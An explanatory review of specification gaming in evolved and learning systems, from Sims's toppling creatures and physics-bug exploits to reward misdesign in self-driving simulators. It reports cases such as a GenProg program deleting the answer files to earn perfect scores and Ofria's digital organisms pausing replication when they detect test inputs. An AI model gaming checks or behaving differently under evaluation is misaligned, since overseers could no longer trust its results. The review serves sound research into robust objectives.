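This score gives a vehicle the same reward for each step it survives whether it crosses the arena or goes nowhere, but a vehicle that crosses the arena keeps meeting walls. Even the simulated flies, which were rewarded for walking, stood still when the penalty for collisions was too high. These vehicles could not stop, so they came as close as they could by turning in the tightest possible circle.

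Rotating on the spot keeps a vehicle from hitting walls, but protects it less from other vehicles. If the others all drive at the same speed in random directions, a vehicle that stays put still meets about 79% as many of them as one that drives straight. However, the simulator identified which vehicle had caused each collision by checking whether the crash would still have happened if only that vehicle had moved. Eraqi and colleagues appear to have ended a life only when the evolving vehicle caused the collision, and a vehicle rotating on the spot rarely causes one.

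A reward for speed would not have prevented this, because the rotating vehicle moved as fast as any other. Tehrani-Saleh's early flies also collected their full walking reward by circling. The score needed to reward something that circling does not achieve, such as reaching each new part of the arena. This had been unnecessary on the narrow version of the track, where the vehicles could not make a U-turn and so had no room to circle.

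Giving rotation zero fitness is a narrower fix than rewarding exploration. It removes the behaviour the researchers had seen, but a vehicle driving in a wider circle might escape detection. With this fix, the vehicles evolved to avoid others, though they specialised. The best controllers lasted between 2,115 and 3,050 steps when the other vehicles moved as they had during evolution, but only between 136 and 1,080 steps when they moved differently. Eraqi and colleagues then added new movement patterns one at a time and averaged the scores. After three patterns, the average was about 1,853 steps.

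Adding a penalty to a movement reward can also backfire, as it did with the artificial walkers in *Emergent Morphology*. Their bodies and gaits evolved together, and their basic score was the distance they travelled from their starting point in 1,000 time steps. Many walkers swung their heads wildly to shift their weight, or used them as an extra foot, so the experimenter added penalties for moving the head and for hitting it on the ground. When the penalty for head movement was too heavy, the whole population stopped moving.

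A simple version of the score shows why. Let D be the distance travelled, L the length of the path the head traces and w the weight of the penalty:

fitness = D − w × L

The head has to travel with the body, so the distance it moves, L, is at least about as large as the distance walked, D. If early walkers bob their heads so much that L is three times D, any penalty weight above 1/3 makes walking score lower than standing still. A walker with a perfectly steady head would still score higher than standing still at a weight of almost 1, but it would be hard to evolve. With smaller penalties, the rest of the body evolved both to walk and to keep the head steady.

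### How researchers collected the anecdotes

Reports like these are scattered, and many such results are never published in a journal because researchers usually fix the bug or rewrite the fitness function, then publish the experiment that worked. To preserve these stories, Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution. They received 90 submissions, chose 32 and made the contributors co-authors, so that the accounts came from people who had worked on the experiments.

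They call the result a "greatest hits" collection, which can show that exploits happen but not how often. They suggest that a survey of researchers could measure how common such surprises are. They also warn about hindsight bias, because an exploit often looks obvious once explained.

The anecdotes fall into four groups: badly specified fitness functions, bugs that evolution uncovered, valid solutions that exceeded expectations, and results that resembled biology. The first two roughly match the earlier distinction between flaws in the score and flaws in the world.

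### Falling over instead of walking or jumping

In 1994, Karl Sims published work on virtual creatures made of connected blocks, whose bodies and controllers evolved together in a simulated physical world. For walking, he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during a ten-second simulated lifetime. Sims hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or snake-like movements. According to Lehman and colleagues, they instead evolved to be tall and rigid and fall over, and some somersaulted to keep moving.

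When a rigid pole topples about its foot, its centre of mass moves sideways by half the pole's height. A 4 m pole therefore averages 0.2 m per second over ten seconds, and one twice as tall averages 0.4 m per second. A mutation that lengthens the body raises the score immediately, whereas walking requires several parts to move in coordination. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began, so that it could not gain speed by falling.

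Peter Krcah, who built on this work, wanted to evolve creatures that jumped. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced some real jumpers, about 15 cm tall, that rose about 7 cm off the ground. It also occasionally produced tall towers that scored well without moving.

Krcah then scored creatures by how far above the ground they lifted the block that had been lowest at the start. A motionless tower now scored nothing, and some creatures appeared to jump almost ten times as high as before. When Krcah watched them, he saw long, thin poles with a few large blocks on top. They kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

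The table compares three bodies on these scores and on a third possible score, the gap between the ground and whichever part is lowest at each moment. The jumper has the dimensions that Krcah observed, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Body | Highest centre of gravity | Highest position of the block that started lowest | Largest gap under the whole body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm tall | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
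| Motionless tower, 100 cm tall | 50 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Top-heavy pole, 100 cm tall, falling head first | 80 cm | 70 cm | about 0 cm |

The second score failed because it kept tracking the same block after another part of the body became the lowest. Measuring the gap under the whole body is closer to what people mean by jumping, and it ranks these three correctly. But a tall creature with a heavy head might still exploit this measure by snapping a light leg up beneath itself, which would open a large gap while the creature dropped.

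### One push and a long glide

Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, describe a similar series of repairs in their own version of Sims's system. They scored swimmers by how far the centre of mass moved during a trial. Many populations converged on creatures that gave one strong push, glided and stopped. These creatures did much better than most of the random ones in the first generations. Once they had taken over, the population often could not easily evolve repeated strokes.

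The length of the trial affects how much this strategy earns. In their simulated water, drag grew with the square of speed. If a creature starts at 1 m per second and drag slows it by v² metres per second in each second, where v is its current speed, then after t seconds it has travelled

distance = ln(1 + t) metres

A creature that makes one stroke and then glides can cover 2.4 m in 10 seconds, more than the 2 m covered by a creature that swims steadily at 0.2 m per second. After 50 seconds, the glider has covered only 3.9 m and the steady swimmer 10 m. Taylor and Massey used trials of 10 to 50 simulated seconds. They suspected that longer trials would sometimes have favoured repeated strokes, but longer trials also slow down evolution. Even a long trial can't guarantee that a creature will keep swimming after the trial ends.

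Another fix, which Sims had used, is to give more weight to speed near the end of the trial. In the example, the gliding creature has slowed to 0.09 m per second after 10 seconds, less than half the speed of the steady swimmer. Taylor and Massey found that this kind of score helped, although populations still got stuck fairly often. But if the program adds up the distances from separate parts of the trial, it has to reward either movement in any direction, which removes the pressure to swim straight, or movement in one direction that the experimenter picks.

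Some creatures exploited the way the program measured position. They started folded up and unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass without any swimming. Taylor and Massey tried several other measures, including the distance covered by whichever body part had moved least. They concluded that there often seemed to be some way to score highly without the intended behaviour. A detailed enough score could presumably exclude every unwanted strategy, but they had hoped to obtain creatures from a general description of what they wanted. Each repair moved their score further from the aggregate class, one of the seven described earlier. But simple scores did sometimes work, and their runs also produced creatures that swam like snakes and others that moved like corkscrews.

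### Faults in the simulated world

A reasonable fitness function can still produce useless behaviour if the simulation contains errors. When Sims evolved swimmers, the program's motion calculations accumulated errors during fast movements. Some creatures twitched small body parts rapidly and gained enough energy from these errors to shoot through the water. Jumpers exploited a fault in the collision code by knocking two corners of their own bodies together in a certain way, which threw them into the air. The fix was to correct the physics, after which other ways of moving evolved.

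Nick Cheney and colleagues met a similar problem when they evolved soft-bodied robots to move across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator based the length of its time steps on the number of cells in a robot's body, using longer steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, before the program detected the contact. The program then pushed them back out. According to Lehman and colleagues, this gave the robots extra energy, and they moved quickly across the ground by vibrating.

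If the program's push behaves like a spring, that would explain why longer time steps helped so much. A cell falling at a given speed sinks twice as far in a step twice as long, and a spring compressed twice as far stores four times the energy. Cheney's group changed the rule for choosing the time step, set a larger minimum body size and increased the damping on contact with the ground.

In the video game NERO, released in 2005, players train simulated robots that evolve while the game is running. Players can place walls in the robots' way so that they evolve to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight up and over the walls, because of a little-known bug in the game's physics engine. After the team fixed the bug, the robots evolved to walk around the walls as intended. The task itself was sound once the walls were solid,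 so it didn't need a penalty for hitting them.

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved programs to control the brakes on a cable that catches aircraft landing on a carrier. A good score required stopping the aircraft with little stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. Feldt expected progress to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. This made Feldt suspicious, and after finding no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, Feldt turned to the physics simulator. The programs were applying forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and was sometimes recorded as zero, so the score treated an enormous force as no force at all.

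Evolved programs can exploit a fitness function by altering the files used for scoring. In one project with GenProg, a system that evolves repairs to faulty software, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched correct answers stored in text files. One evolved program deleted the files, and because of how the researchers had written the test, it and all the others then received perfect scores.

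Some faults are hard to remove entirely. Taylor and Massey used a commercial physics engine, and creatures evolved movements too violent for it to calculate. Errors built up until the body parts flew off in random directions. Shorter time steps would have made such failures rarer but slowed every trial. The researchers instead counted the engine's warnings, checked for impossible speeds and stopped the trial of any creature that exceeded a limit.

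### Patterns in the test

Experimenters can also give away the answer through the order in which they present a task. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune studied how neural networks can learn something new without losing what they learned earlier. Their simulated organisms met a series of objects, some nutritious and some poisonous, and received a reward or punishment for eating them. The researchers changed which objects were nutritious from one generation to the next, so the organisms had to learn this during their lives.

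The networks that evolved scored highly but had almost no connections and ignored most of the information about the objects. Lehman and colleagues explain that food and poison had always alternated, so a network could choose correctly by doing the opposite of what it did last time. The researchers removed the pattern by presenting the objects in random order, which made alternating between eating and not eating right only half the time. A network that learns which objects are edible does equally well in either order, so the change also distinguishes the two strategies.

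Something similar happened to Seth's low-noise robots, which crossed the charger by accident because the arena never changed. In both experiments, the fixed conditions removed the need for the ability the researcher wanted to study.

Organisms can also exploit differences between the test and the main environment. To prevent digital organisms from evolving faster replication, Charles Ofria tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received the inputs that marked the test. Ofria then made the test inputs match those in the main environment, which helped, but organisms that sped up only some of the time could still pass by chance. He eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the main environment and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

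### Surprises that solved the problem

Some unexpected strategies are not failures. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) used the Avida platform to study how organisms evolve to use memory. Each organism lived on its own grid containing a trail of food. It could sense whether its current cell was part of the trail and whether the trail turned there.

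The researchers doubled an organism's bonus for each new cell it reached on the trail and halved it for each move off the trail. A larger bonus made the organism run faster, and so copy itself sooner. There was no penalty for going back over cells it had already visited. An organism could detect the end of the trail only by stepping past it, so the researchers thought the best possible strategy was to overshoot by one step and lose half the bonus.

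One organism did better by counting its steps, turning round at the right distance and going back along the trail without leaving it. Counting was not part of the score. The organism's genome had grown from 100 instructions to 185, and its earliest ancestors could only copy themselves.

Step-counting was more limited than the elegant, perfect solution that Lehman and colleagues describe in their retelling. In the original report, it evolved in only one of 50 populations and worked perfectly only on trails with right turns. On trails with left turns, the same organism overshot by one step. When Grabowski and colleagues lengthened a familiar right-turn trail, the organism turned back before reaching the end. On an unfamiliar left-turn trail, it turned the wrong way at the first corner, and on a long, unfamiliar right-turn trail, it reached the end but failed to reproduce. Grabowski and colleagues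 describe the strategy as brittle in unfamiliar environments.

During evolution, each organism encountered one of four trails, two with only right turns and two with only left turns. Counting to a fixed number depends on the trails varying so little, much as the food-and-poison networks depended on food and poison alternating.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built small two-wheeled robots with two light sensors each and evolved them to approach a lamp. *Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002) explains how the robots evolved without a central computer. Each robot kept a running "energy level" that reflected how well it was doing. The higher this level, the more often the robot broadcast a mutated copy of one of its genes, and the less likely it was to accept genes from others. Successful genes therefore spread between robots while the robots carried on with the task.

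The researchers wondered whether evolution would produce another of Braitenberg's designs, in which each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so that the robot turns towards the light. Some of the evolved robots backed into the light instead. Others spun in loops that gradually carried them towards it.

Lehman and colleagues report that spinning had several advantages, although it looks wasteful. It kept working at high motor speeds, where the Braitenberg design could not correct its course fast enough. It was also less affected by differences between individual robots and less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner. Spinning was much easier to evolve because a very large range of connection strengths produces it, whereas the Braitenberg design needs a delicate balance.

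### Telling an exploit from a solution

Spinning earned a high score in both experiments, but it defeated the purpose of Eraqi's and served that of Watson and Ficici's. The table compares five of the behaviours on two questions that may not be answerable from a score alone.

| Evolved behaviour | Did what the experimenter wanted | Worked under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle rotating on the spot | No | Probably, but no reported test |
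| Tall creature falling over | No | Probably, but no reported test |
| Networks alternating between eating and not eating | No | No, if the order is random |
| Step-counting on a trail | Yes, on familiar right-turn trails | Mostly not |
| Spinning towards a lamp | Yes | Yes, at higher speeds and on different robots |

Testing a behaviour under new conditions is useful, but it does not reliably identify exploits. A tall creature can fall over on any flat ground, so its exploit can pass the test. The step counter failed when the trail changed, although everyone involved regarded it as a success. A failed test shows that a strategy depends on details of its original environment, and whether this matters depends on what the strategy is for.

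The same behaviour can count as a success or a failure depending on the purpose of the experiment. Ellefsen and colleagues counted alternation as a failure because they were studying learning. If they had only wanted a controller for a machine that always delivers food and poison in turn, the tiny networks would have been an excellent design. Grabowski and colleagues were studying memory, so a step counter interested them even though it could handle only a few trails.

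A borderline case comes from Antoine Cully's work on a six-legged robot. The team wanted a large collection of gaits that the robot could use if it was damaged. They used MAP-Elites to search for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the robot couldn't walk without its feet touching the ground, but in simulation the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

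The robot's gait meets the criterion in a way that nobody intended, as Krcah's falling poles did. Lehman and colleagues still class it as a valid solution, which seems right because the robot did walk without using its feet and the team wanted unusual gaits. The team would have had to reject the gait if they had also wanted the robot to carry a camera on its back.

Sometimes experimenters recognise a requirement only when a result violates it. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a design for a lens system that outperformed two earlier solutions by a factor of two and met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 m thick. The specification did not rule this out because an optical engineer would not normally think to do so. Designers repair such a case by adding the requirement they had always wanted but had never written down.

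Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their evolved organisms regularly as well as checking the scores. Krcah's figures appeared to show a tenfold improvement in jumping until someone watched the creatures and saw them fall. Lehman and colleagues also recommend looking for ways to exploit a score before using it.

Watching evolved behaviour can reveal faults even when the organisms achieve what the score was meant to measure. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved controllers that moved a simulated robot arm to a target in mid-air. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long, though the arm still reached its targets. When they watched the arm move, they found that the change had accidentally disabled its main motor, and that it was instead slowly turning its elbow away from the target and then whipping it back, so that its momentum swung the whole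 robot round.

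## Simulated ecosystems without a fixed fitness function

Many of the exploits described so far began with a badly written fitness function. Some artificial life researchers removed the function instead of repairing it. Their organisms live together in a simulated world and reproduce if they can, so selection is implicit. This leaves no score to exploit, but the researchers still have to decide how much energy food provides, how much energy movement uses, and which organisms die when the world fills up. Organisms have evolved to exploit those decisions too.

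### Programs that copy themselves

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer populated by short programs. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray objects to simulators that choose which organisms to copy, because organisms in them are "not free to invent their own fitness functions". In Tierra, a program has to copy itself. To do so, it needs processor time, which Ray compares to energy, and free memory, which corresponds to living space.

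Ray started each run with one hand-written program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Random errors introduced variation. Once the copies filled 80% of the memory, which held about 60,000 instructions, the system began deleting programs from the front of a queue. Older programs tended to be nearer the front, and programs that caused errors moved forward. Programs could not overwrite one another, but they could read and run their neighbours' code.

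Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. The original program locates parts of its own code by searching for short marker patterns. A one-bit change in the marker for its copying routine can make it identical to the marker for the end of the program. The mutant then measures its own length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lack the copying routine. When one of these offspring searches for the routine, it finds a neighbour's and runs that.

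Parasites had only 45 instructions to copy, so they multiplied faster than their hosts in runs that favoured short programs. When hosts became scarce, parasites could no longer find the copy routine they needed and died off, and the hosts recovered. Ray also found hosts that resisted parasites, and a parasite that got past the resistance. Other programs drove the parasites extinct by taking over the processor of any parasite that ran their code and using it to copy themselves. The descendants of these programs could copy themselves only in groups. Cheats with 27 instructions then settled between the group members and captured their processors.

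Nobody had specified any of this, but Ray had specified how the system shared out processor time. Each program's turn was proportional to its length, s, raised to a power, p. If copying takes time in proportion to length, then

copies per unit of time ∝ s^(p − 1)

When p is 0, a 40-instruction program copies itself twice as fast as an 80-instruction one. The two are equally fast when p is 1, and the longer one is twice as fast when p is 2. Under selection for small size, programs shrank to as few as 22 instructions and copied themselves in 146 processor steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor. Under selection for large size, one run produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions. Changing p reversed the direction in which genome size evolved, even though p is not a fitness function.

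### PolyWorld and the price of an action

Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes a world closer to an animal's. Its organisms move around a plain where food grows. Each sees a strip of coloured pixels, which feeds into a neural network with outputs for eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, adjusting the field of view and lighting up part of the body. Genes determine the body and the general layout of the network. The network changes during life by Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together and uses no reward.

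Everything an organism does costs energy:

energy spent per step = strength × (Σ price × activation + neural cost + fixed drain)

The activation, from 0 to 1, is how strongly the network drives an action, and the sum covers all seven actions. The energy the network uses rises with its number of neurons and connections. Organisms regain energy by eating plants or carcasses, and they can kill each other for their carcasses. Two organisms reproduce if they overlap while both have their mating output switched on.

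PolyWorld still had a temporary fitness function for populations that could not yet sustain themselves. The program could top up such a population with random organisms or with offspring of the organisms that scored best. The function rewarded eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy left. Some populations never needed this help, while others never became self-sustaining. Yaeger reports behaviour only from the successful runs, including four simple ways of life.

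| Yaeger's name | Behaviour | What made it work |
|---|---|---|
| Frenetic joggers | Ran straight ahead at full speed, always ready to eat and mate | A world without edges, with enough food and mates to run into by chance |
| Indolent cannibals | Stayed near their relatives, mating with, killing and eating them | Mates close by and free energy for newborns |
| Edge runners | Ran round and round the edge of the world | Mates and carcasses concentrated along one line |
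| Dervishes | Turned rapidly | Deadly drops at the edges of the world |

The cannibals benefited from a mistake in early versions, which gave newborns energy that their parents had not supplied. If, for example, a newborn has 40 units and each parent uses 5 on mating, the family gains 30 units, and a parent can collect much of that by eating its child. If the parents have to supply the 40 units themselves, the family loses 10 with each birth. After Yaeger required parents to supply the energy, cannibalism appeared only in occasional outbreaks, mostly near corners where clumsy organisms gathered.

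Yaeger also tried removing the food that dead organisms left behind. Colonies of this kind still evolved, so Yaeger concluded that their main advantage was a ready supply of mates. Energy given to newborns without being taken from their parents could have helped even without carcasses, because a newborn could live and mate for a while before it had to eat. Yaeger does not specify whether parents were already giving up energy to their offspring in that test.

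None of the four ways of life requires eyesight. In more varied populations, some organisms sped up when they saw something, fled from attacks or fought back. A few slowed to graze when they reached food. Organisms circled food or followed one another in only one simulation, the most recent that Yaeger describes.

The amount of energy each action uses shapes behaviour much as reward and penalty terms do. Suppose an organism running blindly finds a 50-unit piece of food every 200 steps, so it gains an average of 0.25 units per step. If running and staying alive use 0.2 units per step, it can live without looking where it is going. At 0.3 it starves, and a population can survive only if its members find food more efficiently. The designer therefore has to set energy use high enough to make perception worthwhile without killing the early organisms, much as Tehrani-Saleh and Adami had to choose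 a collision penalty. Yaeger found that populations flourished in energy-rich worlds and struggled in poor ones.

A motionless organism in PolyWorld uses up its energy and dies unless food or prey comes within reach, whereas a motionless fly scored zero indefinitely.

### The case against written scores

Channon and Damper (2000), in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, consider fitness functions fundamentally inadequate for producing behaviour too complex for people to design. They argue that selection by a written score can favour only what the score specifies, so anything genuinely new must come from interactions within the simulated world. They cite Zaera, Cliff and Bruten's attempt to evolve schooling in simulated fish, which apparently failed because a formula that captured schooling was at least as hard to write as a controller that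 produced it.

Channon and Damper also discuss a hybrid system by Sannier and Goodman, in which organisms gained "strength" by eating and reproduced when they had enough. Food grew in two areas with opposite seasons. Some organisms evolved to stay in one area, while others travelled between the two, arriving at each in its summer. The travellers could not survive alone, because an area produced less food if no organisms ate there between their visits. Channon and Damper attribute these two ways of life to the interactions between organisms rather than to the strength score.

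Their argument depends partly on how they define emergence. If an evolved solution surprises its designer by exploiting an unknown property of the simulated body, they attribute the surprise to the designer's ignorance and do not count it as emergence. Under a broader definition, such as the one used for the homing robots, written scores have produced many emergent behaviours. But their practical point about schooling, that some behaviours are easy to recognise but very hard to score, does not depend on the definition.

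Channon and Damper also look for remnants of designed selection in earlier ecosystems, and count Tierra's deletion queue as one. They point out that two single-bit changes to Ray's markers can produce both a parasite and a host that captures it, so the marker system contributed a lot to the arms race. In *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, they describe energy in PolyWorld as an implicit fitness function. They suspect that learning during life, rather than genetic change, produced most of PolyWorld's behaviour, and suggest checking this by giving newborns random networks.

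Geb is a simulated world with no energy, no learning and no rule for deleting organisms. Its organisms live on a grid, usually 20 squares by 20, and can turn, move forward, and reproduce with or kill the organism in front of them. An organism dies only if another kills it or a newborn takes its square.

In every run, the first species to dominate turned in circles while trying to fight and reproduce at the same time. Its members mated with an organism just before killing it, and the offspring usually landed on the far side of the victim, out of the killer's way. Channon and Damper later found "rebels" that turned to face the circling organisms and held their aim. Counts of killing and reproduction suggested that more species followed, but the researchers could not work out what these did differently.

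Geb does not model energy, so turning, fighting and reproducing use none, and an organism saves none by being selective about when it does them. Leaving energy out of a world is a design choice, just as setting the energy used by each action would be. Channon and Damper acknowledge that the rules for interaction and development in such a world are analogous to a fitness function. They also report that Geb's results were comparable with PolyWorld's but did not exceed them.

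Turning in circles was an exploit for Eraqi and colleagues' vehicles, but not for the organisms in Geb or PolyWorld's dervishes, because nobody had asked them to do anything else. An engineer who needs a particular behaviour from such a world still has to reward it with energy or offspring. Even that may not be enough. In Cicala and colleagues' world, the first copiers crowded out problem-solving.

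### Inherited goals and learned behaviour

An organism that learns from reward needs some way to judge outcomes during its life, so it cannot use its total number of descendants, which is settled only after it dies. *Learning and evolution* notes that the senses provide plenty of information, but that this information indicates only very indirectly how well an organism is doing. Evolution may be able to turn it into an internal reward.

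Ackley and Littman (1992) modelled this process in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*. Their simulated agents had to avoid predators and find plants to eat, and each inherited two neural networks. An evaluation network turned what the agent sensed into a single number rating its situation, and an action network chose what to do. Learning adjusted the action network during the agent's life, while the evaluation network stayed fixed.

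The reward was the change in evaluation from one step to the next. If an agent's evaluation of its situation rose from 0.3 to 0.6 after it stepped towards a plant, the reward was 0.3, and learning made that step more likely in similar situations. Offspring inherited their parent's evaluation network and original action network, with mutations, but nothing their parent had learned. Agents reproduced if they stayed alive and gathered enough energy, and no formula scored them.

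Suppose one agent's evaluation network gives high values to nearby plants and another's gives them to nearby predators. Both agents learn to reach the situations their own networks rate highly, so the first eats and reproduces while the second gets eaten. Learning increases reward as the agent's own network defines it, while selection acts on survival and offspring. Learning therefore favours the same behaviour as selection only to the extent that evolution has shaped the evaluation network to reward that behaviour.

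The agents' evaluations can also stop matching what helps them survive again. If agents inherit an action network that already keeps them away from predators, they rarely get close enough for a bad evaluation of predators to harm them. Selection then has little effect on that part of the evaluation network, so mutations can accumulate there. The agents would appear well adapted until something disrupted their inherited avoidance of predators.

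Ackley and Littman found that evolution and learning together were more successful than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation.

### Entities that revise their own rewards

In Ackley and Littman's model, only mutation and selection could change what an agent found rewarding. Bailey (2024), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tested a faster method called RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation). The paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

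Bailey's simulated animals, or "Ents", eat plants, mate and die in a world where every action uses energy. They share one policy, trained by reinforcement learning on their combined experience. An Ent's reward is a sum of seven terms, each multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficients start at 1 for reproduction and 0.3 each for eating and picking up a coin. Dying early subtracts 1 point, and the coefficient for this and other kinds of pain never changes.

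The coins are useless and take time and energy to collect. Bailey included them to represent a rewarded habit that could become dangerous. With a fixed policy, populations survived a steady supply of up to 30 coins every 10 seconds but always died out at 50 or more, because the Ents spent too much time collecting them.

Under RULE, a mother passes on her reward coefficients with small changes. For each term, the program compares the reward she has accumulated with an inherited expectation for her age. If she has received more than expected, her child inherits a higher coefficient and a higher expectation, and if less, both are lower.

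Under this update, a mother who collects unusually many coins passes on a stronger reward for collecting them, whether or not coins are useful. Differences in the number of offspring correct for this. Suppose each update raises or lowers the coefficient by 0.01, and mothers who collected few coins have three children for every one born to mothers who collected many. The coefficient then changes by an average of (0.01 − 3 × 0.01)/4, or −0.005, per birth.

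In the main experiment, the coin supply started at 10 coins every 10 seconds and rose steadily. After 10,000 seconds, it had reached 107 coins every 10 seconds in the slower version and 150 in the faster one. Bailey varied what could change in response to the growing supply.

| What could change | Slower increase in coins | Faster increase in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Died out | Died out |
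| Inherited body traits | Died out | Died out |
| Learned behaviour | Died out | Died out |
| Learned behaviour and body traits | Died out | Died out |
| Learned behaviour and rewards | Survived | Survived |
| Learned behaviour, rewards and body traits | Survived | Died out |

Learning with fixed rewards kept populations alive about 50% longer but did not prevent extinction. Bailey points out that collecting fewer coins would have earned the Ents more reward over a longer life, so the original rewards did not make extinction the best policy. But the learners died out before discovering this better policy, and unlike most learning systems, they could not start again. The immediate trade-off also worked against survival, because four coins earned more reward than an early death took away.

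When the rewards could change, the coin coefficient fell towards zero, and the population survived even when more than 250 coins arrived every 10 seconds. The Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer left food or mates to get them.

Bailey then made the coins useful or harmful. When the coins supplied energy and made reproduction more likely, their coefficient rose to its maximum of 1. This took about 4,000 seconds when the benefit was strong and about 8,000 when it was weak. When the coins were poisonous, the coefficient fell almost to zero. In another test, Ents that had never encountered coins started with a coefficient of 0.001. They continued to ignore useless coins but learned to collect beneficial ones.

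A feedback effect in RULE probably speeds up these changes. A mother's total reward from coins is the number she collects multiplied by the coefficient. If the coefficient falls from 0.3 to 0.2, 20 coins bring her 4 points instead of 6. She may then fall short of her inherited expectation and lower the coefficient further, even though she collected as many coins as before. The expectation also adjusts, which limits the effect. The same process can push a rising coefficient higher. The opposite results for beneficial and harmful coins suggest that survival and reproduction still determined the direction of change.

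The method could also allow reward hacking. Learning increases the rewards that mothers accumulate, and larger totals raise their children's reward coefficients, so a population's rewards could increase without its members living any better. Bailey looked for this under constant conditions and found no systematic rise in the coefficients.

RULE still leaves many choices to the designer. Bailey picked the seven terms, found workable starting values by trial and error, and fixed the value of pain. RULE can change the weight of an existing term but cannot add a term for something the designer never considered. The Ents also began with a policy that Bailey had trained by restarting the world each time the population died out.

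When body traits could evolve as well, the results differed greatly between the two rates. With the slower increase, the Ents became smaller and shorter-lived and reproduced at a much lower body mass. Their population became the largest in any of the experiments and eventually collected coins about as fast as they arrived. These Ents survived despite the habit that had killed earlier populations. With the faster increase, the population died out in repeated runs. Bailey suggests that harmful combinations of traits reduced the population before the rewards had time to adjust, which left even more coins for each survivor.

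## Evidence from learning systems given similar objectives

Bailey's Ents died out when they had to learn under fixed rewards that no longer suited their world. Most learning systems also use a fixed reward function, which a designer writes in advance. Researchers who train cars and robots often use the same two terms as the fly experiment, a reward for progress and a penalty for collisions. Their results therefore show whether standing still, ignoring collisions and other unplanned strategies also appear when behaviour is learned instead of evolved.

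### When parking scores higher than driving

In the fly arithmetic, the penalty determined how many dangers an organism had to recognise before walking scored higher than standing still. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, made a similar comparison into a test for the reward functions of self-driving cars. They imagined three trips. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it drives well but crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked. Let S, C and K be the total rewards for the successful, crashed and parked trips. If C is lower than K, then

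successful trips needed to make up for one crash = (K − C) / (S − K)

Adding 0.5 for the half-finished trip and multiplying by the length of a trip gives the break-even distance between collisions. A car that drives further than this earns more than a parked one.

For example, suppose S is 10, C is −10, K is −5 and a trip is 1 km long. A success earns 15 points more than parking and a crash earns 5 points less, so one successful trip makes up for three crashes. The break-even distance is 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.83 km per collision. The table compares this example with three published reward functions.

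| Reward function | Crash halfway (C) | Parked (K) | Success (S) | Successes needed per crash | Break-even distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, 1 km trip | −10 | −5 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.83 km |
| LeTS-Drive (2019), driving through crowds, 40 m trip | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 25 | 1.02 km |
| Isele and colleagues (2018), crossing junctions, 20 m trip | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 0.11 km |
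| CARLA's original reward (2017), 1 km trip | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None | None, because the crash scores higher than parking |

CARLA's original reward gave 1 point per metre and subtracted 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage. Leaving the lane in the crash could subtract another 2 points, equal to the reward for driving two metres. A crash reduced the total reward mainly by ending the trip, so the car could not earn more points.

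Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and could apply the test to nine reward functions, published between 2017 and 2020. All but two, LeTS-Drive and the junction system, gave the crashed trip a higher total than the parked one. By their estimate, drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US drive about 2,000 times as far between police-reported collisions as the LeTS-Drive reward requires to favour driving over staying parked. One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes do no harm.

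The exact distances depend on assumptions. LeTS-Drive subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision at v metres per second. At the system's average speed of 1.35 m per second, the collision penalty is 2,326 points. Knox and colleagues print a crash total of −516, which omits the speed term, but their distance of 1.02 km includes it. They assumed that the parked car keeps losing points for 120 seconds. If it lost them for only 60 seconds, the break-even distance would be 3.2 km.

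A designer could pass the test by raising the penalty. LeTS-Drive would need a crash penalty of about 4.4 million points to require 2,000 km per collision. But a learner that still crashed once in a thousand trips would then earn more by staying parked, and it could not improve without driving. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this objection and suggest starting from a competent policy, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the driving improves.

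### Agents that freeze and agents that crash at once

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, describe how a learner in simulated traffic comes to stand still. They trained cars that all used copies of the same policy. Each car earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. Cars could continue after a collision and incur further penalties.

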